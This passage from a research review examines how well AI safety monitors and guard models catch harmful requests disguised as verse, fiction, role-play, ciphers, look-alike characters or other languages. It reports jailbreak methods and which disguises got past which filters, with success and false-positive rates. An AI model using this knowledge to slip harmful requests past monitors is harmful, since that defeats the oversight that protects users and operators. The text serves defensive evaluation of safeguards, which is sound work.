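In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) found that harmful requests in verse succeeded an average of 62% of the time across 25 chat models when people wrote the poems, and about 43% of the time when a language model converted the requests to verse.

In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), Galisai, Cifani and colleagues extended the idea to five literary and scholarly styles and 31 models. They took requests from AILuminate, a public safety benchmark, and had a language model restyle each one while keeping its harmful goal. The attack success rate was 3.84% for the plain requests and 55.14% for the restyled ones. The rate ranged from 37% to 65% between styles and varied even more between developers. Anthropic's models answered 17% of the restyled requests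 harmfully and OpenAI's about 42%, while several developers' models exceeded 65%. The restyled requests also ask the model to interpret a text, so these rates combine the effect of the style with the effect of the extra task.

These figures measure how often chat models fail to refuse, not how often a separate monitor would miss the content. They are still somewhat encouraging about monitors because of how the answers were graded. Three language models read each answer, which counted as unsafe if at least two of them classified it that way, and people settled the uncertain cases. Apart from those cases, a panel of prompted monitors caught every answer counted in the 55%. An operator who ran the same panel on every reply could have blocked those answers, though running three large models per message would be expensive. The benchmark doesn't show how many harmful answers the panel missed, or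 how many harmless answers about poems and theology it would have flagged. It also doesn't measure how well guards would do if they read only the disguised prompt and not the answer.

### Recognising the form and answering anyway

In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) examined how one open model, Qwen3-14B, processes verse internally. The model gave unsafe answers to 125 of 1,197 harmful requests in prose (10%) and 563 of 1,200 in verse (47%).

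The researchers recorded the model's attention, the weight it gives each earlier token when producing the next one, over the first 50 tokens of each answer. They condensed these weights into 72 averages, one for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers and six kinds of token in the prompt, such as figurative language and punctuation. A linear classifier trained on these averages distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Similar classifiers trained to predict whether the answer would be unsafe were right only 67% of the time for prose and 66% for verse, compared with about 50% for guessing.

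The model's attention therefore differs clearly between poems and prose, yet the model still answers almost half of the poems. The difference is limited evidence that the model recognises poetry as such, because the classifier may partly be detecting length. The poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, and spreading attention over more tokens tends to lower the average per token. Every request was harmful, so we can't tell from the study whether the model recognised the harm.

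The researchers also added or removed one poetic device at a time, using 30 pairs of prompts for each. On average, each change affected whether the answer was safe in about 16% of cases. Adding rhyme to 30 refused prose requests led to seven unsafe answers, but Sorokoletova and colleagues attribute all seven to the rhyme displacing explicit words. A monitor that relies on those words would probably fail on the same requests.

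*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that a chat model misled by role-play often recognises the harm in a request but fails to act on it. Role-play raised the share of 520 harmful requests that Llama 3.1 70B answered harmfully from 2.5% to 34.2%. For the requests that went from refusal to a harmful answer, a harm-recognition score computed from the model's internal state remained at 0.741. A second score, for how far that signal carries through to the start of the reply, was only 0.067, compared with 0.174 for requests that the model still refused. If this account is right, a monitor needn't fail in the same way, because it only has to recognise the harm.

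Guard models can fail in a related way, however, because many of them are chat models with further training. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that two guards sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them, in 13.6% of responses from Nemotron-Safety-8B and 11.1% of those from Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. Operators can contain much of this problem by blocking any message for which the guard doesn't return a valid verdict, and by never showing the guard's text to the user.

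### Filters on both sides of the chat model

The broadest test of monitors against disguised requests comes from Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. They combined five public collections and removed near-duplicates, which left 417 harmful prompts, and they paired each one with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They then disguised the harmful prompts with ten published attack methods, including fiction, paraphrase, code and gradual escalation over several turns. The disguised prompts went to seven chat models, and six filters judged the results:

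- OpenAI's moderation service
- Llama Guard
- PromptGuard and InjecGuard, two small classifiers that look for attempts to manipulate a model
- GradSafe, which examines how a language model's parameters would have to change to make it comply with the prompt
- o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, used as a prompted monitor

All of these except GradSafe checked both the prompt and the reply. A harmful item gets through only if the filter passes both. Let $x_i$ be a disguised prompt, $y_i$ the chat model's reply and $F$ the filter, with $F = 1$ for a flag and $F = 0$ for a pass. For $N$ harmful items,

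$$\text{pass rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[F(x_i)=0]\cdot\mathbf{1}[F(y_i)=0]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise, so the product is 1 only when both checks pass. Suppose a filter flags 80 of 100 prompts and 50 of the replies. Its pass rate is 20% if all the flagged replies belong to prompts it also flagged, and lower if any belong to the other 20 prompts.

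Some published figures break this limit. For one method aimed at GPT-4o, PromptGuard flagged 99% of the prompts, but the table lists a pass rate of 29%. The study's individual figures therefore need some caution, although the large differences between filters recur across chat models.

The next table gives the results for DeepInception, the method that relies most directly on fiction, with GPT-4o as the chat model. The plain figures come from a separate test on the undisguised prompts.

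| Filter | Harmful prompts flagged, plain → fiction | Harmless plain prompts flagged | Pass rate, fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% → 73% | 5% | 26% |
| Llama Guard | 96% → 88% | 6% | 13% |
| PromptGuard | 100% → 100% | 100% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 47% → 54% | 6% | 27% |
| GradSafe | 97% → 15% | 12% | 85% |
| o3 | 99% → 99% | 14% | 0% |

Fiction had little effect on OpenAI's moderation service and a moderate effect on Llama Guard, but GradSafe went from catching nearly everything to missing most of it. Xin and colleagues say GradSafe failed because it depends on a particular format, a direct request followed by a reply that begins with "Sure".

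The pass rate counts every disguised prompt, whether or not the attack worked, so it does not measure the share of harmful replies that reach the user. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to only 5% of the DeepInception prompts. Most of the 26% that passed OpenAI's filter therefore drew replies that the study did not count as harmful, and the filter was right to pass those replies.

The results for o3 have the opposite problem. It flagged 77% of GPT-4o's replies to these prompts, while the study's judge counted only 5% as successful attacks. The judge's strict standard may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the filter was instructed to check whether the text *describes* harmful behaviour. Much ordinary crime fiction does, so a monitor prompted this way could flag a story that wouldn't help anyone cause harm.

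Other methods in the study misled the chat model far more often than they misled the monitors. One method got harmful answers from GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time, but Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service flagged all its prompts. Another, called ReNeLLM, rewrites requests and sets them inside other tasks. GPT-4 Turbo gave harmful answers to 90% of these rewritten requests, but only 32% of them got past OpenAI's moderation service, and almost none got past o3 when it was used as a filter.

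### Did the filters recognise the content or the disguise?

Xin and colleagues mainly conclude that nearly every attack method can be detected by at least one filter. Their results support this, but it means less than it appears to, because one of the six filters, PromptGuard, also flagged all 417 harmless prompts, and a filter that flags everything will detect any attack. An operator also can't choose the best filter for each method afterwards. Running all six filters and blocking any prompt that at least one of them flagged would have blocked every harmless prompt in the study.

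PromptGuard may have done poorly because of how Xin and colleagues used it. They added together its separate scores for jailbreaks and for injections, which are instructions planted in text from a third party. The test prompts are typically instructions themselves, so nearly all of them could have received high injection scores. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports that a filter called PromptGuard flagged only 0.6% of a different set of harmless prompts, though the version and settings may also have differed.

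The evidence from o3 is better. Its pass rate was below 5% in most tests, and it flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. That false-positive rate is still high for a public service, though the harmless prompts were deliberately close in topic to the harmful ones. Across the filters, false alarms included requests about the history of bomb technology and a request for a poem about the Holocaust.

But even o3's figures can't show whether it recognised the harmful content under the disguise, because the researchers tested the harmless counterparts only in plain form, never in the same fictional scenes or paraphrased tasks. A filter that flagged anything resembling a nested story, much like monitor A in the worked example, could therefore score near 100% on the disguised harmful prompts and still show a low false-positive rate. In use, it would block harmless requests from novelists, teachers and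 people playing text adventures.

InjecGuard flagged 47% of the harmful prompts in plain form but 100% of them when they were presented as a coding task. The disguise can't have made the harmful content clearer, so InjecGuard was probably reacting to the disguise itself. Its developers partly intended this, since a detector of manipulation should notice manipulative formats, but it makes the detection rate on disguised text weak evidence that InjecGuard can recognise harmful content.

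*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examines a defence against injections in systems that connect models to outside tools. It compares 747 harmless texts with wrapped versions of the same texts. One module, which applies fixed rules, flagged 6% of the texts on their own and 100% when wrapped. The complete defence flagged 21% on their own and only 3% when wrapped. The study concludes that the text inside the wrapper evidently did not determine whether the complete defence flagged wrapped harmless texts. Without the unwrapped versions, the 3% would have looked like a good false-positive rate.

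### Harmless requests in the same disguise

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, ran the missing comparison for one guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B. They mainly studied monitors that read a model's internal state and used Llama Guard as an independent reference. They took 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests from WildJailbreak, a public dataset that puts the same kinds of jailbreak wrapper around both. One harmless request places a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science inside a fictitious scenario.

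Llama Guard's miss rate and false-positive rate on these prompts add up to 0.50, where a coin flip would give 1.0 and a perfect monitor 0. Its recall is therefore 50 points higher than its false-positive rate, compared with 27 points for monitor B and 80 for monitor C in the worked example. Llama Guard recognises a good deal of content under these disguises, but it also makes many errors. The sum doesn't show how many of those errors are missed harm and how many are false alarms.

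Changing the cut-off would not recover all of the loss. Llama Guard's AUROC was 1.000 on plain prompts but 0.811 on the full test set of 2,248 prompts, which also includes slang, misspellings, persuasive arguments and harmless requests with alarming words. On the full set, a randomly chosen harmless prompt therefore scored above a randomly chosen harmful one about a fifth of the time.

Mishra and colleagues also ran the same test set through 15 chat models to compare their errors with the guard's. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. They then adjusted Llama Guard's cut-off so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as each chat model had refused. At those settings, it caught about 40% of the harmful prompts, somewhat more than the chat models refused.

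However, Llama Guard and the chat model mostly caught the same prompts. Llama Guard flagged only 19% of the harmful prompts that the chat model answered, but about four times that share of the ones the model refused. Persuasive framing worked especially well against both. Of 750 harmful requests with a justifying argument added, at least 568 both got an answer from Qwen3-8B and passed Llama Guard. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found a similar overlap for other guards and suggests that chat models and guards both respond to how explicit a request is.

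This overlap matters because a second safeguard is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. If the guard had caught prompts independently of the chat model, it would have flagged about 40% of the prompts the chat model answered too, but it flagged only 19%.

The figure has two limitations. First, Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of a list of refusal phrases. When they checked 135 such replies to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help, and most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. So the overlap is between prompts that escape the guard and prompts that escape an explicit refusal, which is a larger group than successful attacks. Second, the cut-off is stricter than some operators would choose.

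Nobody seems to have published the equivalent test for verse, in which a guard model would classify harmful and harmless poems on matched topics. The test would be easy to run because a language model can turn both kinds of request into verse, though someone would have to check that the harmful poems still contain the original requests.

### When the reply itself is fiction

Monitors that read the reply face a different problem if the chat model answers in the style of the request. Eiras and colleagues found that some safety judges missed more harmful responses when these were retold as stories. For *Voices Across Registers* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), one expert read 200 replies that chat models had written as fan fiction and, without seeing the automatic verdicts, decided whether each gave usable harmful content. Refusals, vague answers and fiction without practical detail counted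 as harmless. The expert judged 147 replies harmful and 53 harmless.

| Judge | Recall | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 41% | 2% | 39 points |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59% | 13% | 46 points |
| WildGuard | 57% | 2% | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 76% | 4% | 72 points |

The harmless replies here include some in the same fictional style, and the judges flagged few of them, so they evidently did not treat fiction as harmful in itself. Instead, they failed to notice harmful detail inside the fiction, which is monitor B's pattern. The prompted monitor did best, perhaps because it was instructed to rate how specific and convincing each answer was, which is close to what the expert was looking for.

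The recall figures are probably lower than the judges' recall on fan-fiction replies in general. Luo and colleagues sampled 100 replies that at least two of the four judges had flagged and 100 that fewer than two had flagged. The first group makes up about 73% of all the replies but only half the sample, so the sample contains too many difficult cases. Correcting for this raises the two-judge rule's recall from 67% to about 85% and its false-positive rate from 2% to about 5%. The single judges' recall would presumably rise too, but the published totals are not enough to calculate by how much.

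This selection may also explain part of the contrast with Eiras and colleagues' results, in which Llama Guard 3 caught 98% of harmful responses retold as stories. Those stories also started from responses that were already harmful, whereas the chat model in Luo and colleagues' sample wrote fiction from the start, so the usable detail may take up only a small part of a long scene. A guard that gives one verdict for the whole text could miss that detail simply because of the text around it, even if it would flag the detail by itself.

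## Can monitors read ciphers and altered characters?

Anyone who knows the language can still read a reworded text, but they may not be able to read one whose characters have been changed. Typos, look-alike letters from another alphabet, and invisible characters between the visible ones leave the words easy to recover. A cipher replaces every character according to a rule, so the reader can't read the words until they reverse the replacement.

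Research in 2023, including work by Wei and colleagues, established that some chat models could follow encoded requests. This does not show whether a separate monitor can read such requests, or whether it acts on what it reads.

### What altered characters do to tokens

Many language models split text into tokens with a tokeniser built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Common words end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay in short pieces. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character passage from a famous speech into 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple letter-substitution cipher, so the average token shrinks from 4.8 characters to 2.1.

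A look-alike letter has a similar effect on a single word. The word looks the same to a person, but it no longer matches its usual token, so the model gets a few rare pieces instead. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) reports that such letters also weaken a detector of machine-written text, for the same reason. However, a model can often still work out the meaning from the other letters and the neighbouring words.

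Enciphered text contains no such clues. The model has to work out the letters from unfamiliar tokens, reverse the cipher and reassemble the words before it can assess the content. A chat model can write out the decoded text first, but a guard model that gives its verdict immediately has to do all of this internally.

Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, measured how often chat models misunderstand encoded or altered text. Five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, about the size of many guard models, received 300 harmful requests in seven forms. The models misunderstood 0.3% of plain requests, 0.7% of those with invisible characters, 6.3% of those with look-alike letters, 36.5% of those with digits and symbols in place of letters, and 65.6% of those that were fully encoded. Some models said they had decoded a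 request but then answered a different one, in one case by giving a recipe for tomato sauce.

Harmful answers fell from 22.9% for plain requests to 0.1% for encoded ones, mostly because the models misunderstood the encoded versions of 299 of the 343 requests that had drawn harmful answers in plain form. The exact rates are uncertain because the automated grader labelled replies to heavily altered text as misunderstandings more often than a human annotator did. Still, a monitor's inability to read a cipher is a serious weakness only if the chat model can read that cipher.

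### Fifteen monitors, with harmless prompts as a control

*On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) is the broadest test of monitors on altered text. Bassani and Sanchez tested 13 guard models, plus the general model Mistral 7B with two different moderation prompts. They altered 100 blatantly unsafe requests from a public test suite and applied most of the same alterations to 100 safe requests. Typos and camouflage changed only the keywords in each request, while the ciphers changed all the letters.

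The table gives recall followed by the false-positive rate for three of the guards.

| Alteration | Llama Guard 3 8B | Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | ShieldGemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% / 0% | 99% / 1% | 72% / 0% |
| Mixed typos | 92% / 0% | 98% / 12% | 60% / 0% |
| Vowels removed | 78% / 2% | 100% / 49% | 45% / 0% |
| Digits and symbols for letters | 90% / 21% | 100% / 92% | 59% / 3% |
| Letter-substitution cipher | 26% / 3% | 79% / 74% | 0% / 0% |
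| Signal code | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Number code | 29% / 48% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |

None of the four versions of Granite Guardian missed more than 7% of harmful requests altered with typos or camouflage, even when the researchers counted the most effective alteration for each request. But these guards also flagged between 7% and 62% of safe requests with typos, and at least 92% of safe requests with digits and symbols in place of letters. Bassani and Sanchez suggest that the guards learned to treat camouflaged keywords as unsafe whatever the request. Llama Guard 3 8B missed more harmful requests but was better at telling them from safe ones. With vowels removed, its recall was 76 points above its false-positive rate, compared with 51 points for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B.

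Someone who can try several alterations will get more requests past a monitor than these averages suggest. No single kind of typo got more than 13% of harmful requests past Llama Guard 3 8B, but 20% got past it with at least one of the five kinds. With at least one of six kinds of keyword camouflage, 32% got past it according to the paper's table (its text says 30%). ShieldGemma 9B missed 48% with typos and 64% with camouflage by the same measure, though it missed 28% of the requests when they were unaltered.

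Ciphers had a much larger effect. In 41 of the 45 combinations of three ciphers and 15 monitors, recall was less than 10 points above the false-positive rate. In most of these, the monitor passed everything or flagged everything. The other four all involved the letter-substitution cipher, and the largest difference was 28 points. Even that difference may overstate how much the monitors could read, because the paper does not describe matching the safe and unsafe requests by length or topic.

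Bassani and Sanchez also wrote veiled versions of the harmful requests by hand, using euphemism and hints, because automatic rewriting often changed the meaning. The Granite Guardian models missed 3% to 9% of these, and the other monitors missed 21% to 51%. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32%, more than it missed with any single kind of typo or camouflage. Every word in a veiled request is readable, so these misses are more like the failures on metaphor and fiction than the failures on ciphers. The test included no veiled safe requests for comparison.

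### Recognising a known attack

The same study tested attacks designed to get harmful answers from chat models. One attack placed each request in 84 role-play and instruction templates that users had shared online. Llama Guard 3 8B missed only 10% of the resulting harmful prompts, but nine of the 15 monitors missed every harmful request in at least one template. MD-Judge, a guard trained on such attacks, caught every harmful request but also flagged 89% of the safe requests in the same templates. Some of those flags may be reasonable, since the templates themselves can contain harmful text.

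Another attack scrambles a request and presents it as a programming task. In the four variants that use code, Llama Guard 3 1B flagged every request, harmful or safe, so its 100% recall is not evidence that it could read the scrambled text.

DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack that Xin and colleagues also tested, allowed a more direct check. Granite Guardian missed at most 2% of harmful requests in the original template. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the template but kept its logic, Granite Guardian's miss rate with the most effective of five scenes rose to between 29% and 98%, depending on the version. ShieldGemma 9B's miss rate rose from 33% to 80%. The researchers infer that both model families may have been trained on the original template or something close to it.

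They also computed short meaningless suffixes tailored to each monitor. A suffix of just one token led the monitors to miss 44.5% of harmful requests on average. The method for finding these suffixes uses the monitor's parameters, so this rate doesn't apply to someone without access to them.

### Newer guards on altered Russian text

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) tested more recent guards on Russian requests altered in eight ways, including inserted symbols, changes of case, and text typed in the wrong keyboard layout. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B still performed fairly well on the altered text, with recall falling from 92% to 85% and its false-positive rate rising from 3% to 5%. Llama Guard 4 caught more harm in the altered text, with recall rising from 62% to 84%, but its false-positive rate also rose, from 7% to 24%.

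The recall figures compare the same 345 harmful requests before and after alteration, but the false-positive rates compare different sets of harmless requests. The plain set has 4,234 harmless requests, while the altered set comes from only 450 of them, which the developers chose to match the harmful ones by topic. The developers' own guard had a false-positive rate of 1.6% on the full plain set, 5.3% on the 450 matched requests before alteration, and 13.9% after alteration. Topic matching alone therefore accounts for nearly a third of that guard's apparent increase, and probably for some of Llama Guard 4's. Oblakov and colleagues also wrote this test set and used it while developing their guard, so that guard's good results on the set are less informative than those of the other guards.

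These results suggest that some current guards can read moderately altered text. They provide little evidence about true ciphers, since most of the eight alterations leave the words recognisable.

### Failing to read and failing to act

To find out whether guards fail to read encoded harm or fail to act on it, Zhang and colleagues compared each guard's verdict with its activations. They call the first a capability failure and the second a policy failure. Crossing the two measurements gives four outcomes:

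| | Guard flags the prompt | Guard passes the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Activations represent the harmful content** | Flagged on content | Failure to act |
| **Activations do not represent it** | Flagged for another reason, such as the encoding | Failure to read |

The study tests Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench and 100 harmless ones on matching topics, each in plain text and under 19 reversible encodings. Twelve of the encodings are ciphers or codes, two reorder letters or words, and five are surface changes such as look-alike letters and invisible characters.

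To test whether the guard represented a prompt's content, the researchers trained a linear probe to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in plain text, then applied it without retraining to the guard's activations for the encoded prompts. If the guard recovers the meaning of an encoded prompt, its activations should resemble those for the plain version closely enough for the probe to work. A probe trained on the encoded prompts would be easier to fit but harder to interpret, because it could learn any regular difference between the harmful and harmless strings, even if the guard had not recovered any words.

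The researchers ran the probe at two positions in each of the guard's 32 layers and kept the highest of the 64 AUROCs for each encoding. They read the verdict from the same pass through the network by checking whether the guard scored the "unsafe" label higher than the "safe" label.

### How the controls removed most of the findings

The best of 64 results can look good by chance. Zhang and colleagues first allowed for this by randomly reassigning the labels "harmful" and "harmless" 200 times and finding the best AUROC each time. An encoding passed if the real result beat at least 95% of the random ones. By this standard, Llama Guard seemed to represent harmful content under 17 of the 19 encodings and WildGuard under 12. Both guards flagged almost nothing under most of the encodings, so they often seemed to represent harmful content without flagging it.

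Most of that disappeared once the researchers controlled for prompt length. The harmful prompts averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and a rule based only on length reaches an AUROC of 0.654. Encoding preserves this difference, so the probe could rank the prompts partly by length. They repeated the test, exchanging labels only between prompts of similar length. In this version, six encodings passed for Llama Guard and seven for WildGuard.

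The next control set a minimum AUROC using text that the guards almost certainly can't read. A guard can't be asked to write out a decoded message because it only returns verdicts, so the researchers asked the general models from which the two guards were built. Llama 3.1 8B never recovered the text under 12 of the encodings, and Mistral 7B never did under 14. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) likewise found that the Llama model couldn't decode two common encodings. If $\mu$ is the probe's average AUROC on the undecodable encodings and $s$ is their standard deviation, the minimum is

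$$\text{floor} = \mu + 2s$$

This left four encodings for each guard. It removed a letter-shift cipher that had produced the study's most striking early result. The probe had classed 77 of 100 harmful prompts in that cipher as represented, while Llama Guard flagged none of them. The general model can't decode the cipher, so the probe was probably responding to some surface feature of the text.

The last check tested whether the probe had memorised individual prompts. The encoded prompts were versions of the same 200 prompts it had trained on, so it could have learned, for example, that a particular prompt about volcanoes was harmless and recognised it in encoded form, without any general measure of harm. To rule this out, the researchers trained the probe on half the plain prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell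 from 0.985 to 0.845, and one more encoding dropped out for Llama Guard.

| Control, applied in order | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Random relabelling | 17 | 12 |
| Relabelling within similar lengths | 6 | 7 |
| Floor from undecodable text | 4 | 4 |
| Held-out prompts | 3 | 4 |

The comparison with plain text in the same wrapper then removed one of WildGuard's four encodings, the one where it flagged harmless wrapped text more often than encoded harmful text. That left the same three encodings for both guards: look-alike letters, invisible characters and reversed word order. Zhang and colleagues treat reversed word order only as a control because every word stays intact.

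### What survived

The verdicts don't depend on the probe. The table shows recall and false-positive rates, calculated from the published recall and the published differences between the harmful and harmless groups.

| Form | Llama Guard 3 8B | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, no wrapper | 98% / 23% | 99% / 45% |
| Look-alike letters | 92% / 39% | 75% / 23% |
| Invisible characters | 83% / 29% | 71% / 23% |
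| Reversed word order | 65% / 29% | 73% / 29% |
| Twelve ciphers and codes (recall only) | 0% to 2% | 0% |

Invisible characters reduced WildGuard's recall by 28 points and its false-positive rate by 22. WildGuard still separated harmful from harmless prompts nearly as well as before, so a different cut-off might recover much of the lost recall. Llama Guard's separation fell by slightly over 20 points with either look-alike letters or invisible characters. Under another surface encoding, Llama Guard flagged 85 of 100 harmful prompts, while WildGuard flagged none of them.

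The main evidence that monitors represent harmful prompts but fail to act on them comes from invisible characters. With these, Llama Guard represented but passed about 8 of 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard about 7, compared with 17 and 23 before the held-out test. With look-alike letters, the figures were only 3 and 4, and the range across the random splits included zero.

Even the figures of 8 and 7 are weaker evidence than they look. The study counts a prompt as represented if its probe score is higher than those of 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so about a quarter of the harmless prompts also count. If the probe could not tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, about 4 of the 17 harmful prompts that Llama Guard passed would still count as represented, compared with the 8 observed. For WildGuard, which passed 29, the expected figure is about 7, the same as the study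 found. Chance alone could therefore explain WildGuard's result, without any failure to act, and Llama Guard's is only about 4 prompts above chance.

Zhang and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds because a probe trained on half the prompts misses some represented content. Those misses could hide further failures to act, but the figures still include prompts that meet the standard by chance. Zhang and colleagues do warn that the probe's errors would be concentrated among the failures to act.

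Neither guard seems to flag text merely because it is encoded. A guard that did would flag a large share of the harmful prompts written in cipher, but these two flagged at most 2%. The number of harmful prompts flagged without being represented is weaker evidence, because it depends on how representation is measured. In the six surviving combinations of guard and encoding, it was at most 1 in 100 under a lenient standard that half the harmless prompts meet, with a probe trained on all the prompts. With the usual standard and held-out prompts, it rises to between 7 and 26.

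That conclusion doesn't extend to all guards, since several in Bassani and Sanchez's study flagged every safe request under at least one cipher. It may not even hold for Llama Guard 3 8B in other conditions. In the same study, it flagged 48% of safe requests in a number code. It also caught 26% of harmful requests under a letter-substitution cipher, compared with 2% under that cipher in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two studies used different prompts, and Zhang and colleagues added a note naming the encoding, so either difference could have affected the results.

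### Why the ciphers count as unmeasured

Zhang and colleagues record the cipher cases as "unmeasured" rather than "not represented", because the probe result doesn't establish that the guards could not read the ciphers. A guard might represent the content in a form that a linear probe can't detect, spread it over several tokens, or hold it at a position the researchers did not examine.

A model may recover some enciphered content without writing it out. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tested six language models on tasks with text altered by a substitution cipher. The models did slightly but consistently better when the substitution was reversible than when it was not, and an analysis of their internal states found evidence of decoding.

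Failure to read the text is still the more likely explanation for most of the ciphers. The general models could not decode the text even when they had room to write out an answer, and training the guards to give safety verdicts is unlikely to have taught them to decode it. The memory test also supports this explanation. With most of the surface changes, the probe did much better on prompts it had seen in training, so something specific to each prompt survived the encoding. With the undecodable encodings, that advantage was close to zero.

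### The two failures need different remedies

A guard that can't read a cipher needs either readable text, for instance from software that decodes messages before classification, or the ability to read the cipher itself. Stricter training on verdicts won't help, but training can sometimes teach a guard to read a cipher. Oblakov and colleagues trained a small guard to classify most requests typed in the wrong keyboard layout, which amounts to a simple substitution cipher.

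An operator can also detect encoded text without decoding it. Zychlinski and Kainan calculate the average number of characters per token and flag text that falls below about 2.7 to 2.9, depending on the tokeniser. On about 20,000 plain prompts and 100,000 encoded versions, this rule was more than 99% accurate. But it can't distinguish harmful encoded text from harmless encoded text, so it flags a programmer's data as well as a harmful request. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic also split into short tokens, and the method needs a second tokeniser to tell them apart from encoded text.

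If a guard represents harmful content internally but still passes it, the fault is in its verdict, which further training might fix. Another option is to read the content directly from the guard's activations. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Safety From Within* that ordinary guards rely only on their last layer and neglect useful information in earlier ones.

*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) reports a clearer gap between activations and verdicts in a different setting. The researchers compared pairs of records of AI agents' actions that were identical except that one lacked some information about the tool the agent called. The output scores of three guards ranked the unsafe record higher no more often than chance, while a measure taken from the guards' activations ranked up to 94% of pairs correctly. When the researchers instead removed the same information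 about a tool the agent never used, the measure fell to near chance. Because they derived the measure from labelled pairs of the same kind, the result shows that the information was available inside the guards, but not whether the guards had classed it as a sign of danger.

Zhang and colleagues' probe leaves a similar gap, because it doesn't show whether the guard's verdict depends on what the probe finds. Testing that would require changing the relevant activations and seeing whether the verdict changes. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne did this for a different property, how explicit a request is. Shifting Qwen3Guard's activations towards those for more explicit wording raised the share of harmful requests it flagged from 26% to 91%, while a random shift of the same size had almost no effect. A shift learned entirely from harmless prompts raised the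 share to 70%. Explicitness therefore affects this guard's verdict, and a probe for "harm" might partly be measuring explicitness. A similar experiment on prompts with invisible characters could establish whether Llama Guard's few apparent failures to act are real.

Checking the reply can help when a monitor can't read the prompt, if the chat model answers in plain language. Xin and colleagues tested monitors on the attack that scrambles requests inside programming tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B as the chat model, Llama Guard flagged 56% of the prompts and 61% of the replies, and only 20% of the exchanges passed both checks. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 5% of the prompts and 24% of the replies, and 76% of the exchanges passed both checks. The chat model gave harmful answers to only 38% of the prompts, so most of the exchanges were not successful attacks. Checking the reply helps much less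 if the user can get the chat model to answer in cipher too.

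## Does a change of language change the verdict?

Translation changes every word of a text, as a cipher does, but people who write in Turkish or Swahili are usually not disguising anything. A monitor that works badly in those languages may miss harm or block ordinary requests.

Studies of how AI safeguards handle different languages measure three things that are easy to confuse. Some measure whether a chat model refuses harmful requests in another language, and others measure whether a guard model recognises harmful text in that language. A recent study of AI agents translates only the user's request, keeps the agent's action fixed, and measures whether the monitor's verdict on the action changes. A system can fail one of these tests and do well on the others.

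### Do chat models still refuse?

The best-known result comes from Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to put 520 harmful instructions into 12 languages, sent them to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 1% of the English instructions, 53% of those in Zulu and 43% of those in Scots Gaelic. The paper's headline figure of 79% is the success rate for someone who tries each instruction in four low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) and needs only one attempt to work.

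The success rates were lower in Hmong (29%) and Guarani (16%) because about two-thirds of GPT-4's replies in each language were unclear. Some, for example, were nonsense or merely translated the request. GPT-4 did not refuse more often, rejecting only 5% of the Hmong instructions and 18% of the Guarani ones. Yong and colleagues measured only how GPT-4 itself replied, although Demirkiran and Ernstberger cite the study as evidence about safety classifiers.

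Some newer models no longer have this weakness, or have it only slightly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested translated prompts in several languages. In Albanian, Amharic and Bengali, attack success rates were below 1% for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model and OpenAI's gpt-oss, but 9% to 19.5% for Apertus-70B. Very small models can still be much less safe outside English. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026), Llama 3.2 1B gave unsafe answers to 6 of 313 prompts in English, 149 in Japanese and 179 in Bengali. Japanese is not a low-resource language, so a shortage of training text can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3Guard graded these answers, so the counts may be skewed if it makes more errors in some languages than in others.

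### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

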